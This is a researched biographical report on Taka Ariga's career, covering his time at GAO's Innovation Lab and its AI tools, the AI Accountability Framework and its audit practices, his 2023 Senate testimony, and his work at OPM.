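# Taka Ariga: his career from consulting to GAO chief data scientist and OPM chief AI officer

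## Who is Taka Ariga, and what did he do before joining the government?

Taka Ariga is an American data and AI executive. After probably about two decades in consulting, he became the first chief data scientist of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) in October 2019. In 2024 he moved to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), where he was chief data officer and chief AI officer. He now runs his own advisory company, Sol Imagination.

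Ariga has worked on both sides of federal AI oversight. At GAO, which audits other agencies, he helped write the AI Accountability Framework, a June 2021 guide to managing and auditing AI systems. At OPM, he ran the kind of AI program that auditors would use the guide to assess. His exact role in writing the guide is a little unclear. INSA's *Taka Ariga*, a biography from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, lists him as lead author, while the podcast page for EqualAI's *In AI We Trust?* names him and his GAO colleague Stephen Sanford as authors without ranking them.

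### The two agencies and his titles

GAO is part of the legislative branch. GAO (2019) describes itself as an independent, nonpartisan agency that exists to support Congress. It examines how the government uses public funds, evaluates federal programs and policies, and makes recommendations. The Comptroller General, Gene Dodaro, headed the agency when Ariga arrived.

In late 2020, Ariga said that GAO's work had produced more than $215 billion in financial benefits in fiscal year 2019, or 338 times what the agency cost. He was speaking on a podcast for auditors by McGarrity and Moolla, in the episode *Taka Ariga, GAO's Chief Data Scientist & Innovation Lab Director*. GAO calculates the benefits itself, and the total varies considerably from year to year. It reported $66.2 billion for fiscal 2021. The total also depends on whether other agencies make the changes GAO recommends.

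OPM is the government's human resources agency and is part of the executive branch, under the president. The federal civilian workforce numbers more than 2.3 million, according to a press release for the CAIO Connect Podcast (2026). Most of these people work for other departments, but OPM sets personnel policy and looks after data about the workforce as a whole. Ariga moved to OPM in 2024 from GAO, which audits OPM and other agencies.

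A chief data scientist leads the people who analyze an organization's data, though the job varies a lot with the employer. Ariga was the first at GAO but not the first in the government. The White House appointed DJ Patil as the country's first chief data scientist in February 2015, mostly to work on policy. According to Federal News Network's *White House hires DJ Patil, jumps into the chief data officer pool* (2015), he was to shape data practices, build partnerships and recruit data scientists into public service.

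His version of the job was more hands-on because it included running the Innovation Lab, which builds and tests data science and AI tools for GAO's auditors. He told McGarrity and Moolla that he faced a "duality": GAO wanted to use technologies such as AI in its own audits, and it also had to work out how to audit other agencies' use of them.

A chief data officer is responsible for how an agency governs, manages and uses its data. Unlike analysis, this work involves deciding who may see which records, checking whether two systems use the same word to mean the same thing, and judging the quality of the records. The Open Government Partnership, an international body that tracks governments' transparency commitments, links these posts to the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, which President Trump signed on January 14, 2019. Some agencies promoted from within, including the Department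 of Labor, which picked Scott Gibbons after he had spent 20 years in analytical and statistical jobs in its bureaus, while OPM hired Ariga from GAO.

A chief AI officer coordinates an agency's use of AI and the management of its risks. In *Orchestrating Public Sector AI with Taka Ariga*, a Pondering AI podcast interview he gave after leaving government, Ariga discussed staff putting nonpublic information into commercial AI services. If something goes wrong, he said, the vendor is not necessarily liable: "It's me, first of all, as the chief AI officer." The agency then bears the risk as well.

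MeriTalk, a news site that covers federal technology, reported that under OPM's January 2024 job posting, the chief data officer would also serve as chief AI officer and "responsible AI official".

Two undated biographies from Ariga's years at GAO, one from GovExec and a later one, MeriTalk's *Taka Ariga*, list him as a member of the Senior Executive Service. This is a rank held by senior federal managers, most of whom sit just below political appointees. The GovExec biography was written when the Innovation Lab was "newly established", so he seems to have held the rank from early on, and GAO seems to have hired him as an executive rather than a technical specialist. Neither biography shows whether he kept the rank at OPM.

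### From Johns Hopkins to the consulting firms

Ariga has a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from Johns Hopkins University, according to his GAO biography, *Taka Ariga*, which doesn't give a graduation year.

By his own account, Ariga left college without a plan. He told Pondering AI that he started his career when he "ran into this consulting firm", which he did not name and which was doing financial management analytics for the Pentagon. This work analyzes how an organization records and spends its money, so it was closely related to auditing from the start. He did it as a contractor, since he said in the same interview that his public service career began at GAO.

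GAO lists executive positions at Deloitte, Ernst & Young and Booz Allen Hamilton, though short accounts of Ariga's career often name Deloitte as his only previous employer. Nextgov's *GAO Hires First Data Scientist* (2019) lists "several government consultancies, including" those three, so he may have worked at a fourth. The firm with the Pentagon contract could be any of these three or none of them. Booz Allen does much of its business with the military, but nothing Ariga has said in these interviews suggests that it was the firm. The order of GAO's list doesn't help identify it either, because the order could be chronological, reverse chronological or by prestige.

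The pages that list the three firms all draw on one paragraph, which Ariga presumably supplied or approved, so they amount to a single source. Nextgov took the names from his biography. The National Press Foundation, a nonprofit that trains journalists and had him brief its fellows in January 2022, printed nearly the same text as GAO. The list is probably right, because GAO published it under its own name while employing him, and an employer normally has a résumé to check against.

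Descriptions of his work at those employers are much vaguer. GAO describes his clients as audit, compliance, legal and regulated entities. GovExec says he helped organizations find hidden patterns, relationships and anomalies in their data, and applied this work to regulatory, risk and business problems.

A company under investigation, or one that has to satisfy a regulator, has far more transactions than anyone can read, and an analyst's job is to find the few that look wrong. Ariga gave an everyday example in GAO's *Our Innovation Lab* (2019), a blog post that introduced him. A bank statement is a list of transactions, and an analyst can quickly see the spending patterns in it. With several sets of data and harder questions, he said, an analyst can start to infer how the data might behave.

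The biographies name no clients, projects or results from his work at the three firms. They give no dates and no job titles beyond "executive positions", which probably don't cover the whole period, since people don't usually start as executives straight out of college. A conference program or firm publication with his name on it could fill some of these gaps. A few searches turned up none, which is weak evidence that none exists. Nextgov's phrase "government consultancies" is also a bit misleading, because Deloitte and Ernst & Young are large accounting and consulting firms with many private clients, and GAO's blog post says Ariga has experience in both the public and private sectors.

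The biographies do give his years of experience, so we can roughly estimate when he started. *Taka Ariga* (2025), a staff page from the Data Foundation, a Washington nonprofit that works on data policy, gives "over 25" years. It is dated June 9, 2025, so he must have started by June 2000. The other two biographies are undated. GovExec's gives "over 20" years, which also points to 2000 or earlier if it was written in his first year at GAO. MeriTalk's later text gives "over 23".

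How much earlier he started is unknown, because "over" sets no upper limit. A start in the late 1990s or in 2000 is therefore an inference, and it assumes that the biographies count from his first job after college. If that is right and he took no long break, he worked in consulting for at least 19 years before he joined GAO. He then spent less than six years in government.

### How he came into government

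Ariga's job at GAO was new. On January 29, 2019, the agency launched its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) to give Congress more help with scientific and technical questions. GAO's announcement listed an "audit innovation lab" among the team's tasks, and Ariga arrived nine months later to run the lab. His boss, GAO's chief scientist Timothy Persons, told Nextgov that the agency had been analyzing data for decades and already had very good statisticians. It lacked somebody to try out newer methods.

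Ariga's consulting years evidently counted in his favor. GAO's blog post said his hands-on work with audit and legal organizations gave him "a good idea of what lies ahead". Neither that post nor Nextgov's report mentions a search, an application or an approach from GAO. GovCIO Media's *Taka Ariga’s Take on Scaling AI After Public Service*, the summary of a later video interview, calls his path into government "unconventional", presumably because he entered at executive level after a long private career, having never held a government job.

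Ariga told McGarrity and Moolla that he joined the government partly because he wanted audit to force accountability "as opposed to just a compliance exercise". He said traditional audit techniques were becoming outdated. In his view, auditors who checked samples of transactions were working around a shortage of computing power that no longer existed, and a report on AI that took 12 months would come out after the technology had moved on. He was speaking to an audience of auditors about a year into the job, so his explanation is partly a pitch, but it is consistent with his years of doing analytics for audit clients.

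His later remarks are warmer and less specific. On the CAIO Connect Podcast, he called GAO a "candy store" for data scientists because of the amount of public data and policy work there. He told Pondering AI that he was grateful to have begun his public service among auditors, whom he called professional skeptics. AI seems to have become central to his work only at GAO. He said his consulting career was about analytics and data science, and that AI "became really the focus" afterward.

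### The career by date

The record is clearer from October 2019, when Nextgov reported that Ariga joined GAO and spoke to the agency's blog on his first day. The blog post is dated October 29, so he had started by that day. The witness list for *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2023), a hearing held by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on May 16, identifies him as GAO's chief data scientist. He was still speaking for GAO in 2024, according to a library record of *Artificial intelligence* (Ariga, 2024), his testimony to the Committee on House Administration.

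MeriTalk reported that Ariga's first day at OPM "was Monday" but didn't give the date. The year must be 2024, because his predecessor, Ted Kaouk, left in December 2023 and OPM advertised the job in January.

Ariga had probably left OPM by June 9, 2025, when the Data Foundation listed him as a senior fellow and as founder of Sol Imagination. The exact date is unclear from these sources.

| Dates | Post | Source of the date | Conflicts and gaps |
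|---|---|---|---|
| From 2000 or earlier (inferred) | First job, at a consulting firm with Pentagon work | Years of experience in Data Foundation; the job itself from Pondering AI | Firm and job title unknown; may be one of the three below |
| Before October 2019 | Executive position, Deloitte | GAO | No dates or job title |
| Before October 2019 | Executive position, Ernst & Young | GAO | No dates or job title |
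| Before October 2019 | Executive position, Booz Allen Hamilton | GAO | No dates or job title |
| October 2019 to 2024 | Chief data scientist and director of the Innovation Lab, GAO | Start: Nextgov. End: MeriTalk, by inference | Nextgov's headline has "first data scientist"; GAO's title for him was chief data scientist |
| 2024 to about June 2025 or earlier (end inferred) | Chief data officer, OPM | Start: MeriTalk. End: Data Foundation | No calendar date for his first day; GovCIO Media adds the title Director of Enterprise Data and AI |
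| Within his time at OPM | Chief AI officer, OPM | MeriTalk, from the job posting | The posting joined this role to the data post, but MeriTalk announced him only as chief data officer |
| By June 2025 to at least May 2026 | Founder, Sol Imagination | Data Foundation; CAIO Connect Podcast | Founding date not given |
| By June 2025 | Senior fellow, Center for Data Policy, Data Foundation | Data Foundation | The date is that of the staff page, not necessarily of the appointment |

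## What did he build as GAO's first chief data scientist?

Ariga set up GAO's Innovation Lab and ran it until he moved to OPM in 2024. Its staff built dashboards, a fraud-prevention simulator and AI prototypes. In January 2024 he described eight AI projects to Congress, and by March 2026 GAO had three of them in regular use. GAO doesn't appear to have published how much they have saved.

### Why GAO wanted a lab

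Congress prompted the reorganization in a conference report on the 2019 legislative branch appropriations bill, which encouraged GAO to create a new office for its science and technology work and to report back on its plans. GAO created STAA in January 2019 and sent Congress the plan in April (GAO, 2019). Of the team's four groups, only the Innovation Lab was new. The other three came from existing units: the scientists and engineers who assess new technologies, the specialists who check the cost and schedule estimates of big federal projects, and the analysts who audit research programs.

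GAO wanted the lab to find patterns in large, mismatched datasets and get better at preparing and storing them. It also wanted research on how to audit cloud systems and internet-connected devices. The plan mentioned AI only as one of several emerging technologies to monitor for use in financial auditing. By the time Ariga left, AI was a much larger part of the lab's work.

In the blog post introducing Ariga, GAO said he would focus on transforming how the agency "thinks about and uses" advanced analytics. Four weeks into the job, he was mostly busy with "startup activities" and an "internal roadshow" to learn what audit teams were struggling with, according to FCW's *GAO imagines the future of oversight* (2019). He hoped to share the lab's code with other auditors but hadn't yet worked out how to do that without exposing the private data behind it.

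### The Medicare example

GAO's post used Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, to explain what the lab might do. The agency's Medicare auditors had predicted more than a trillion dollars in improper payments over the following decade. Some improper payments go to providers for patients who have died. GAO said its auditors typically looked for improper payments within one data set, and suggested the lab could help them search several large ones at once.

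A file of payments may show only who received care, when, and at what cost, so a payment for somebody who died last year can look normal. To find such payments, an analyst matches the file against a separate file of deaths by Social Security number, name and date of birth, and picks out every payment for care dated after the patient's death. An auditor still has to check the results, since one mistyped number can match a payment to the wrong person.

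With sampling, by contrast, an auditor checks the paperwork behind a random selection of payments and uses the error rate to estimate total improper payments across the program. This is a good way to estimate the total, but it identifies only the bad payments in the sample. If one payment in 10,000 is for a dead patient, a random sample of 1,000 payments has about a 10% chance of including even one of these, while matching the complete files could find most of them.

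GAO also imagined applying AI to the Treasury's general fund and finding "every improper payment without the need for any statistical sampling at all". This seems too optimistic even in principle. If a clinic bills for a visit that never happened, and the patient is alive, neither the payment file nor the death file shows anything wrong. Software might flag the clinic for billing an unusual number of visits, but somebody would still have to check the clinic's records, which can't be done for every payment.

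The Medicare match doesn't appear in GAO's later lists of AI projects. Progress on payments to the dead came instead from a law that GAO had recommended to Congress. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) says the law requires the Social Security Administration to share its file of deaths with the Treasury permanently, to help prevent such payments. This was a success for the agency, but GAO was making recommendations of this kind long before it had a lab.

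### Setting up the lab

The lab first needed a "sandbox", a separate computing environment where staff could test software without risking GAO's working systems. In March 2020, the General Services Administration (GSA), which helps other agencies buy and run technology, announced that it would help GAO configure and secure the lab's cloud computing (GSA, 2020). It would also speed up the lab's "authority to operate", the formal security approval a federal system needs before it goes into use.

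On April 30, GAO asked companies what they could supply under five-year purchase agreements. It was planning for 25 to 100 users, MeriTalk reported, and wanted round-the-clock security monitoring, extra data scientists at busy times, and help buying new technology. This was only a request for information, so it doesn't show what GAO ended up buying.

GAO staffed the lab in 2020 (GAO, 2022). Comptroller General Gene Dodaro told Congress in September 2023 that it had technologists, data scientists and people who had developed AI models elsewhere, according to MeriTalk. The lab also hired a user experience specialist, who studies how people use software, because it had realized that it could otherwise build tools auditors wouldn't adopt (Public Sector Network, *Mindful Government Transformation*).

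Ariga described this period much later, on the CAIO Connect Podcast in May 2026. He recalled difficult early months in an institution built around reducing risk. He said the lab had to build its cloud infrastructure from scratch, create secure environments for testing AI, and develop new procurement rules. The hardest part, he said, was managing change among skeptical colleagues: "Everyone wants innovation, but nobody wants change." He also said he created a flatter structure where employees led projects directly and worked across technical and policy fields.

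GSA's announcement and the request to companies support what he says about cloud computing and procurement, although "from scratch" leaves out GSA's help. Only his own account supports the flat structure and the resistance. The resistance is easy to believe, because GAO's reports are useful only if people can trust them, and its auditors had good reason to be wary of software that is sometimes wrong.

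Ariga told Congress that STAA, the team around the lab, grew from 49 employees in 2019 to 156 in September 2023. That was more than the 100 to 140 that GAO had thought the team might eventually need, but slightly fewer than the 165 it projected in 2022. These figures count all of STAA, including its physicists, cost estimators and policy analysts, so they don't show how many people worked for Ariga. GAO's updates on the team give no separate number for the lab.

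### Dashboards and a simulator

Some of the lab's early work had little to do with AI. During the pandemic, it helped build a public dashboard on COVID-19 vaccine development in a matter of weeks, according to Federal News Network. Its data scientists also automated an internal dashboard that GAO's managers used when making decisions about the agency's offices.

In July 2022 GAO released the ID Verification Controls Simulator, which the lab had helped develop. An official invents a benefits program, chooses how it will check people's identities, and sees how well those checks stop improper payments to computer-generated applicants. Of the lab's early products, this probably comes closest to the hopes of 2019. It could help an agency design better controls, but it doesn't look for bad payments in real data.

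GAO also listed three tools for working with text: Project Sia for monitoring activity in Congress, Project Titan for exploring GAO's reports, and Project Wordworkr for drafting in GAO's house style. Versions of at least two appeared again in Ariga's testimony.

### The eight AI projects

Ariga testified to the Committee on House Administration on January 30, 2024, at a hearing on AI in the legislative branch. He said the lab was prototyping eight AI projects, all following the principles of GAO's AI Accountability Framework. Before starting a project, the lab considered its relevance to GAO's mission, its feasibility and the resources available.

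Three of the eight were late-stage prototypes, three were early-stage prototypes and two were still concepts. GAO has since updated its list, so most of them can be followed to March 2026. Some names have changed, so the matches for the chat tool and the congressional monitor are inferences.

| Project | Stage in January 2024 | Techniques | Stage in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort large volumes of text, such as public comments | Late prototype | Natural language processing, topic modeling, sentiment analysis, semantic matching | Operational |
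| Summarize draft laws that would require work from GAO | Late prototype | Natural language processing, large language model, semantic matching, regular expressions | Operational |
| Copyedit to GAO's style guide | Late prototype | Natural language processing, neural network, sentiment analysis | Not listed |
| Answer questions about published GAO reports | Early prototype | Large language model, prompt engineering, retrieval-augmented generation, measurement of use | Late prototype, as part of a general AI tool for staff |
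| Summarize comments in GAO's employee survey | Early prototype | Natural language processing, large language model | Operational |
| Monitor congressional calendars, press releases and web pages | Early prototype | Natural language processing, large language model, semantic matching | Early prototype |
| Help auditors collect evidence with extended reality glasses | Concept | Computer vision, object recognition, real-time processing of video and sensor data | Not listed |
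| Sort IT help requests and answer questions on internal policy | Concept | Natural language processing, large language model, sentiment analysis, automated escalation | Concept |

Natural language processing refers to software that works with human language. Topic modeling sorts documents into themes by which words tend to occur together. At an IBM event covered by MeriTalk, Ariga said public comments on proposed rules include good technical points and probably "some pictures of cats". The tool groups the comments by theme, and GAO's analysts then concentrate on the useful ones.

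The tool for draft laws uses both regular expressions, which search for exact patterns, and semantic matching, which pairs texts that mean similar things in different words. A regular expression might find a standard phrase requiring the Comptroller General to write a report, and semantic matching might show that two bills require much the same report.

### How the chat tool works

The chat tool is meant to give short answers based on what GAO has published. GAO has thousands of reports, so an auditor who searches by keyword for its recommendations on payments to dead people could be left with dozens to read.

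It uses a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next likely word. By repeating this, the model can write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. But the report she needs may not have been in that text, or the model may mix up two reports, and then it can produce a recommendation that GAO never made. John Clocker of the House's Chief Administrative Office, who testified alongside Ariga, warned that ChatGPT "sounds very confident" even when it makes things up, according to the Committee on House Administration.

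Retrieval-augmented generation reduces this problem by adding a search before the model answers. Ariga named the technique without describing GAO's version, but it usually works like this:

1. Software cuts the reports into short passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar numbers.
2. The auditor types her question. The software turns it into numbers in the same way and finds the passages closest to it.
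3. The software gives those passages to the model, along with the question and an instruction to rely on them.
4. The model writes an answer, ideally with references that the auditor can check.

The model can still give a poor answer if the search misses the right passage. The search might also find an old report whose recommendation an agency has since carried out, and the model might then describe the problem as unsolved.

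The lab also had a financial reason for this approach. At the IBM event, Ariga said GAO couldn't afford to retrain a model, which would cost "tens if not hundreds of millions of dollars". The lab instead applied a model that someone else had trained to GAO's own reports. GAO called the system Galileo and ran it on its own infrastructure so that it could control what went in and came out.

Galileo was in limited use by January 2024. In August 2025, GAO's chief information officer, Beth Killoran, said the agency was preparing to expand it, according to MeriTalk's *GAO to Complete Cloud Transition by December, Expand Galileo LLM* (2025). She said GAO was checking whether Galileo's answers matched those of its staff, with "pretty high success". The article includes no error rate or number of questions tested, so it is hard to know what "pretty high" means. Seven months later, GAO still listed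 its AI tool for staff as a prototype.

### What came of the hopes of 2019

Three of the eight projects reached regular use in a little over two years, which seems respectable for a lab whose job was to experiment. Timothy Persons, then GAO's chief scientist, told an audience in 2021 that the lab was a sandbox and "not meant to be right in line with the mission right now". By that standard, dropping the copyediting tool and the glasses is no disgrace, although GAO doesn't give a reason for either in its list. The congressional monitor is more disappointing, because GAO described a working version in 2022 and it was still an early prototype four years later.

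GAO listed two other tools as operational in March 2026. One turns documents such as PDFs into tables that a computer can analyze. The other searches the audits that organizations must file when they receive large amounts of federal money, and predicts where problems are likely. Ariga had described a version of it at the IBM event as Project FACET, and said it would make auditors "less reactive". It is closer to GAO's core work than a tool for summarizing staff surveys, but GAO hasn't said how accurate the predictions are or named an audit finding that came from them.

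The evidence that the lab saved money is even weaker. In 2019 GAO said the lab's techniques had the potential to save billions of dollars. In 2021, when GAO was reporting $114 in financial benefits for every dollar it spent, Persons told an audience it would be great to reach $1,000. Representative Stephanie Bice later put the return at $145 per dollar for 2018 to 2023, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Legislative Branch Advancement* (2024). That figure covers all of GAO's work, and nobody has shown how much of it, if any, came from the lab. Both of GAO's lists of AI projects have a column for "potential benefits" but none for measured benefits.

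In its *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, GAO acknowledged that it still needed to develop ways to track the costs and benefits of its AI projects and link them to its budget. It plans to draw on some tracking tools the lab already has. GAO may therefore have better evidence of savings than it has published, but the savings are so far unproven.

### The lab without Ariga

Andrew Kurtzman probably leads the lab now. GAO (2026) lists him as a director on its July organization chart, and the lab is the only unit with no one else listed for it. The lab remains part of STAA under John Neumann, who has helped run STAA since it began.

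The lab still tests new tools, but GAO now has a more formal process for reviewing projects. An AI Council, which includes the lab's director, reviews proposed projects and recommends whether GAO should expand, change or end them. A board above the council makes the final decision. GAO rates its own progress as "developing" in governance, choice of projects, training and monitoring. It gives its data and infrastructure the lowest rating, "foundational", partly because it still has to inventory its internal data and assess its quality.

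GAO is also working on AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps with less supervision. Under its rules for generative AI, a person must review AI-generated content and trace it to a source others can verify before auditors use it, and GAO must disclose that it used AI.

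## What was his part in GAO's AI Accountability Framework, and what did he tell the Senate?

Ariga's job at GAO included working out how to audit other agencies' AI. His team's main answer was the AI Accountability Framework, which GAO published on June 30, 2021. He signed the foreword with two colleagues and became the framework's main public representative, but it credits another 28 GAO employees and lists no one as "lead author". In May 2023 he presented the framework to a Senate committee. He told senators that federal AI needed independent checks and that the government was badly short of people with the skills to build, buy or oversee it.

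### How GAO made the framework

Work on the framework began in February 2020, about four months after Ariga joined GAO. Governments already had many principles for AI. The Department of Defense had just adopted five, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. But an auditor can't do much with a word like "equitable" until someone decides which records to ask for and what to look for in them.

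On September 9 and 10, 2020, Comptroller General Gene Dodaro hosted a forum on this problem with 23 experts from 20 organizations. They included Francesca Rossi of IBM, Daniel Kahn Gillmor of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and two officials from the New York State Comptroller's office. The agenda lists Ariga for the opening session, in which six of the experts had seven minutes each to say what auditors should consider. Steven Putansu, a social scientist at GAO, moderated the discussions that followed.

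GAO's staff also conducted 34 interviews and reviewed 68 publications in depth. They compiled a list of practices from the forum and the publications. To count as a "key practice", an item needed support from at least two independent sources. This is a fairly low bar, since a practice could qualify because two reports recommended it, even if nobody had shown that AI systems work better when agencies follow it. GAO says it also applied professional judgment.

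The last step was what GAO calls independent validation. GAO sent the draft to all the forum participants, who included federal officials and staff from inspectors general's offices, and revised it in response to their comments. GAO's own specialists also reviewed the draft. The outside reviewers were independent of GAO, but they had helped supply the practices, so they may not have been the best people to notice what was missing.

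### Who wrote it

The claim that Ariga was the framework's lead author comes from his INSA biography. He signed the foreword with chief scientist Timothy Persons and Stephen Sanford, who ran strategic planning, and the framework lists all three as contacts. That list is alphabetical, so it doesn't rank them. Ariga is the only contact on the summary page, which suggests that he was the executive mainly responsible.

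The acknowledgments list 11 employees as key contributors, starting with Farahnaaz Khakoo-Mausel, the assistant director. Sean Manzano was analyst-in-charge until November 10, 2020, when Dennis Mayo took over. Another 17 people contributed, including Andrew Kurtzman, who probably leads the Innovation Lab now.

The assistant director and analyst-in-charge normally run the day-to-day work on a GAO report, and a director is responsible for the result. Calling Ariga the "lead author" is reasonable if it means that he led the project, but it would be misleading to imply that he wrote most of the text, because the credits don't show who drafted what.

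### The four principles

The framework has 31 key practices under four principles.

| Principle | Aim | Number of practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Put people and processes in place to manage the system | 9: six for the organization, three for the individual system | Set clear goals; assign responsibilities; hire people with the right mix of skills |
| Data | Use data that are reliable and suit the purpose | 8: five for data used to build the model, three for data used in operation | Document where data came from; check for bias |
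| Performance | Make sure the system does what the program needs | 9: four for components, five for the whole system | Define measures of performance; plan human supervision |
| Monitoring | Keep the system reliable and relevant over time | 5: three on continuous monitoring, two on whether to keep or expand the system | Set limits on drift; record corrections; set conditions for wider use |

The split between components and whole systems is useful because a system can fail even when every part works. An agency might buy very accurate software for matching faces to identity cards and still shut out applicants who don't have a phone with a camera.

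Each practice comes with questions to consider and procedures for auditors. Agencies can read both, so they know in advance what an auditor will want to see. The practice on traceability, number 4.3, is typical. It calls on an agency to document the results of its monitoring and any corrective action it takes. The questions are roughly these:

- How well do monitoring and tuning track the system's performance and prevent unwanted effects?
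- Has the agency recorded how often it updates the system, and why?
- Has it recorded what the monitoring showed and what staff did about it?

The auditor then has three things to do:

- Collect the monitoring results, along with logs of corrections and of versions of the system.
- Review them to see whether staff followed the agency's process, whether performance changed over time, and whether staff made the corrections.
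- Interview the developers, engineers, program managers and data scientists about whether the corrections affected performance.

Suppose an agency uses a model to flag suspicious benefit claims. In March, staff notice that the model is flagging too many honest people who have recently moved, and in April they retrain it. An auditor should be able to find the March results, the reason for the change, the new version, and later results showing whether false alarms fell. If the agency has kept only the current version, nobody can check how the model treated a claimant in February. For this reason, experts at the forum wanted agencies to keep a snapshot of every version.

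### His case for independent checks

When the framework came out, Ariga told FedScoop, a federal technology news site, that independent verification was the only way to establish that an AI system wasn't biased. He said this part of the conversation had been "largely missing".

One of the framework's examples partly supports him. US health care organizations had used a model to choose patients for extra care. Its developers left out race but used past health care spending as a stand-in for how much care a patient needed. Black patients tended to spend less than White patients with the same needs, so the model gave them lower risk scores. Researchers discovered the problem when they compared Black and White patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were at higher risk of bad outcomes.

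The developers could have made that comparison themselves, so "the only way" is too strong if Ariga meant the only way to find bias. His argument is stronger if it's about trust, because a developer or agency has an interest in a good result and the public usually can't repeat the test.

An independent check also can't prove that a system is unbiased in every sense. An auditor has to choose which groups to compare and what counts as fair treatment, and participants in GAO's forum said that the definition of fairness can depend on the program. The auditor also needs data on those groups, but one participant said some organizations avoid collecting information on race, sex or age because they worry about being sued for discrimination. Without that information, they can't tell whether a model works worse for some groups.

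The framework has a separate principle for monitoring because even a good audit goes out of date. It distinguishes two kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the information going into a system, compared with the data used to train it. A forum participant gave the example of a model trained on 2019 traffic, which might have been useless in 2020 when the pandemic reduced traffic. Model drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome the model predicts. A phishing filter may suffer from it because criminals change their methods to avoid detection, so old warning signs may become less reliable.

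The framework leaves each agency to set an acceptable range for both kinds of drift and to consider retraining a system that goes outside it. How often to check depends on the system. A phishing filter may need more frequent checks than software that recognizes objects in photos, because the appearance of most objects changes slowly. GAO announced the framework in the INTOSAI Journal, a publication for national audit offices. The announcement, *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, listed drift among the framework's main issues and gave Ariga as the contact.

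In AFCEA's *Federal AI Framework Aims at Accountability, Responsibility*, Ariga also called the framework "really the first of its kind" to turn aspirations into practices, procedures and questions. It may have been the first for US federal agencies, but GAO cites two earlier documents from other countries. The UK's data protection regulator published guidance with a method for auditing AI in July 2020, and the audit offices of five European countries published a guide to auditing machine learning that October.

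### What he told the Senate

Ariga testified before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on May 16, 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared the same day at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing that got most of the attention. Ariga's fellow witnesses were Richard Eppink of the ACLU of Idaho, former White House AI official Lynne Parker, the writer Jacob Siegel, and Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, who had taken part in GAO's forum.

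His written statement summarized the framework and a November 2021 GAO report on digital staff. It repeated the framework's line that auditors play a vital role in the "trust but verify" equation, meaning that someone else should check an agency's AI even though the agency may have good reasons to trust it.

The statement covered staffing at about the same length. Ariga wrote that the government faced "a severe shortage of digital expertise", including in AI. GAO had discussed the problem with technology officials and outside experts in October 2021, and one participant's agency had more than 2,000 open positions requiring digital skills. Participants blamed uncompetitive pay, slow hiring and outdated technology, which makes it hard for skilled people to use what they know.

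One possible solution was a digital services academy, similar to the military academies, to train future civil servants. National advisory groups had already suggested it. GAO's participants thought a master's program might work better than an undergraduate one, because agencies needed people who could lead projects. The statement explained how an academy could help but didn't recommend that Congress create one. An academy would supply more candidates but wouldn't fix pay or hiring by itself.

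The same shortage affects auditors. Forum participants said many auditors lacked the expertise to review a model's code, and one said such an audit could take up to five years. Without more technical staff, independent verification could easily become a check that an agency has the right paperwork.

### His answers to senators

This report's fullest source on the questions is a set of notes by the law firm Akin Gump (2023), which paraphrases the answers. Readers can check his exact words in the hearing record, which the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs printed as S. Hrg. 118-686.

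The chairman, Gary Peters, asked how the framework was working in practice. Ariga said GAO was using it in a number of audits, and some other oversight bodies were using it too. He named three difficulties: agencies could use more guidance for their particular fields, the government needed policies on privacy and compliance, and it needed staff with the skills to apply the framework.

It is unclear whether Ariga supported a federal privacy law. Sawlani, writing for a software industry association, reported that Ariga, Peters and Ho agreed one was needed. In Akin Gump's notes, Ho calls for national privacy legislation, but Ariga asks only for "policies". He may have supported a law in an exchange the notes leave out, or Sawlani may have been wrong to group him with Ho.

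Senator Maggie Hassan said researchers had warned that AI could give dangerous information to bad actors or act against its designers' intentions, and she asked what the government could do to support safety research. According to Akin Gump, Ariga pointed to practices in the framework, such as considering whether a task needs AI at all. This is sensible advice for an agency thinking of buying software, but it doesn't really answer her question, since an agency's decision not to use a model won't stop anyone else from misusing it.

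Senator Rick Scott asked what guardrails would protect children, and whether Snapchat should be allowed to charge users to remove its chatbot. Ariga answered both questions in terms of government programs. He said GAO would rigorously assess technology like Snapchat's if an agency adopted it.

These answers show how narrow his brief was. The framework deals with bias, poor data, opaque systems, drift and weak supervision in AI that an organization builds or buys. It is much less useful for deciding what AI companies may release to the public. Other witnesses took most of the questions on deepfakes, job losses and censorship, according to Akin Gump and Gibson Dunn's *Oversight of AI* (2023). Ariga was there to represent an agency that audits federal programs, so his silence on these subjects isn't good evidence that he thought they were unimportant.

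For the same reason, it is hard to separate his views from GAO's. The written statement was an official GAO product, and Khakoo-Mausel was again listed first in the staff credits. Ariga perhaps came closest to a personal opinion at the end, when Peters asked each witness what Congress should put first. He said agencies should disclose where they use AI in discretionary decisions, but that a workforce with digital skills would make this possible. His point about the workforce is also GAO's position. His remark to FedScoop about "the only way" to verify a system sounds more like his own view.

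### Reach and limits

The framework isn't binding, and the likely consequence of ignoring it is a critical audit. GAO says that not every practice applies to every system, and that the framework doesn't set acceptable levels of performance. One of the data practices covers security and privacy, but GAO gives no specific criteria for assessing cybersecurity or privacy risks.

Leaving out the numbers makes sense because a single acceptable error rate would not suit every use of AI. Peters mentioned at the hearing that the Forest Service uses AI to classify tree canopies, and a mistake there matters much less than one about somebody's medical care. But leaving them out gives the hardest judgment to the agency, which sets its own limits, and then to an auditor, who decides whether they are strict enough. Two competent auditors could disagree. Ariga's remark about guidance for particular fields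 suggests that he saw the problem.

Another weakness is that the framework can encourage US agencies to secure auditors' access to AI systems but can't require it. Eppink told the committee about disabled people in Idaho whose Medicaid support the state had cut using an automated system. When he asked how it worked, he learned that the state considered it a trade secret, and his clients had to sue to find out. The system turned out to be an Excel spreadsheet built on bad data. An auditor could have met the same refusal. Participants in GAO's forum wanted agencies to write access to test results and other key information into their contracts, and GAO noted that Canada's government keeps the right to examine proprietary systems for audits.

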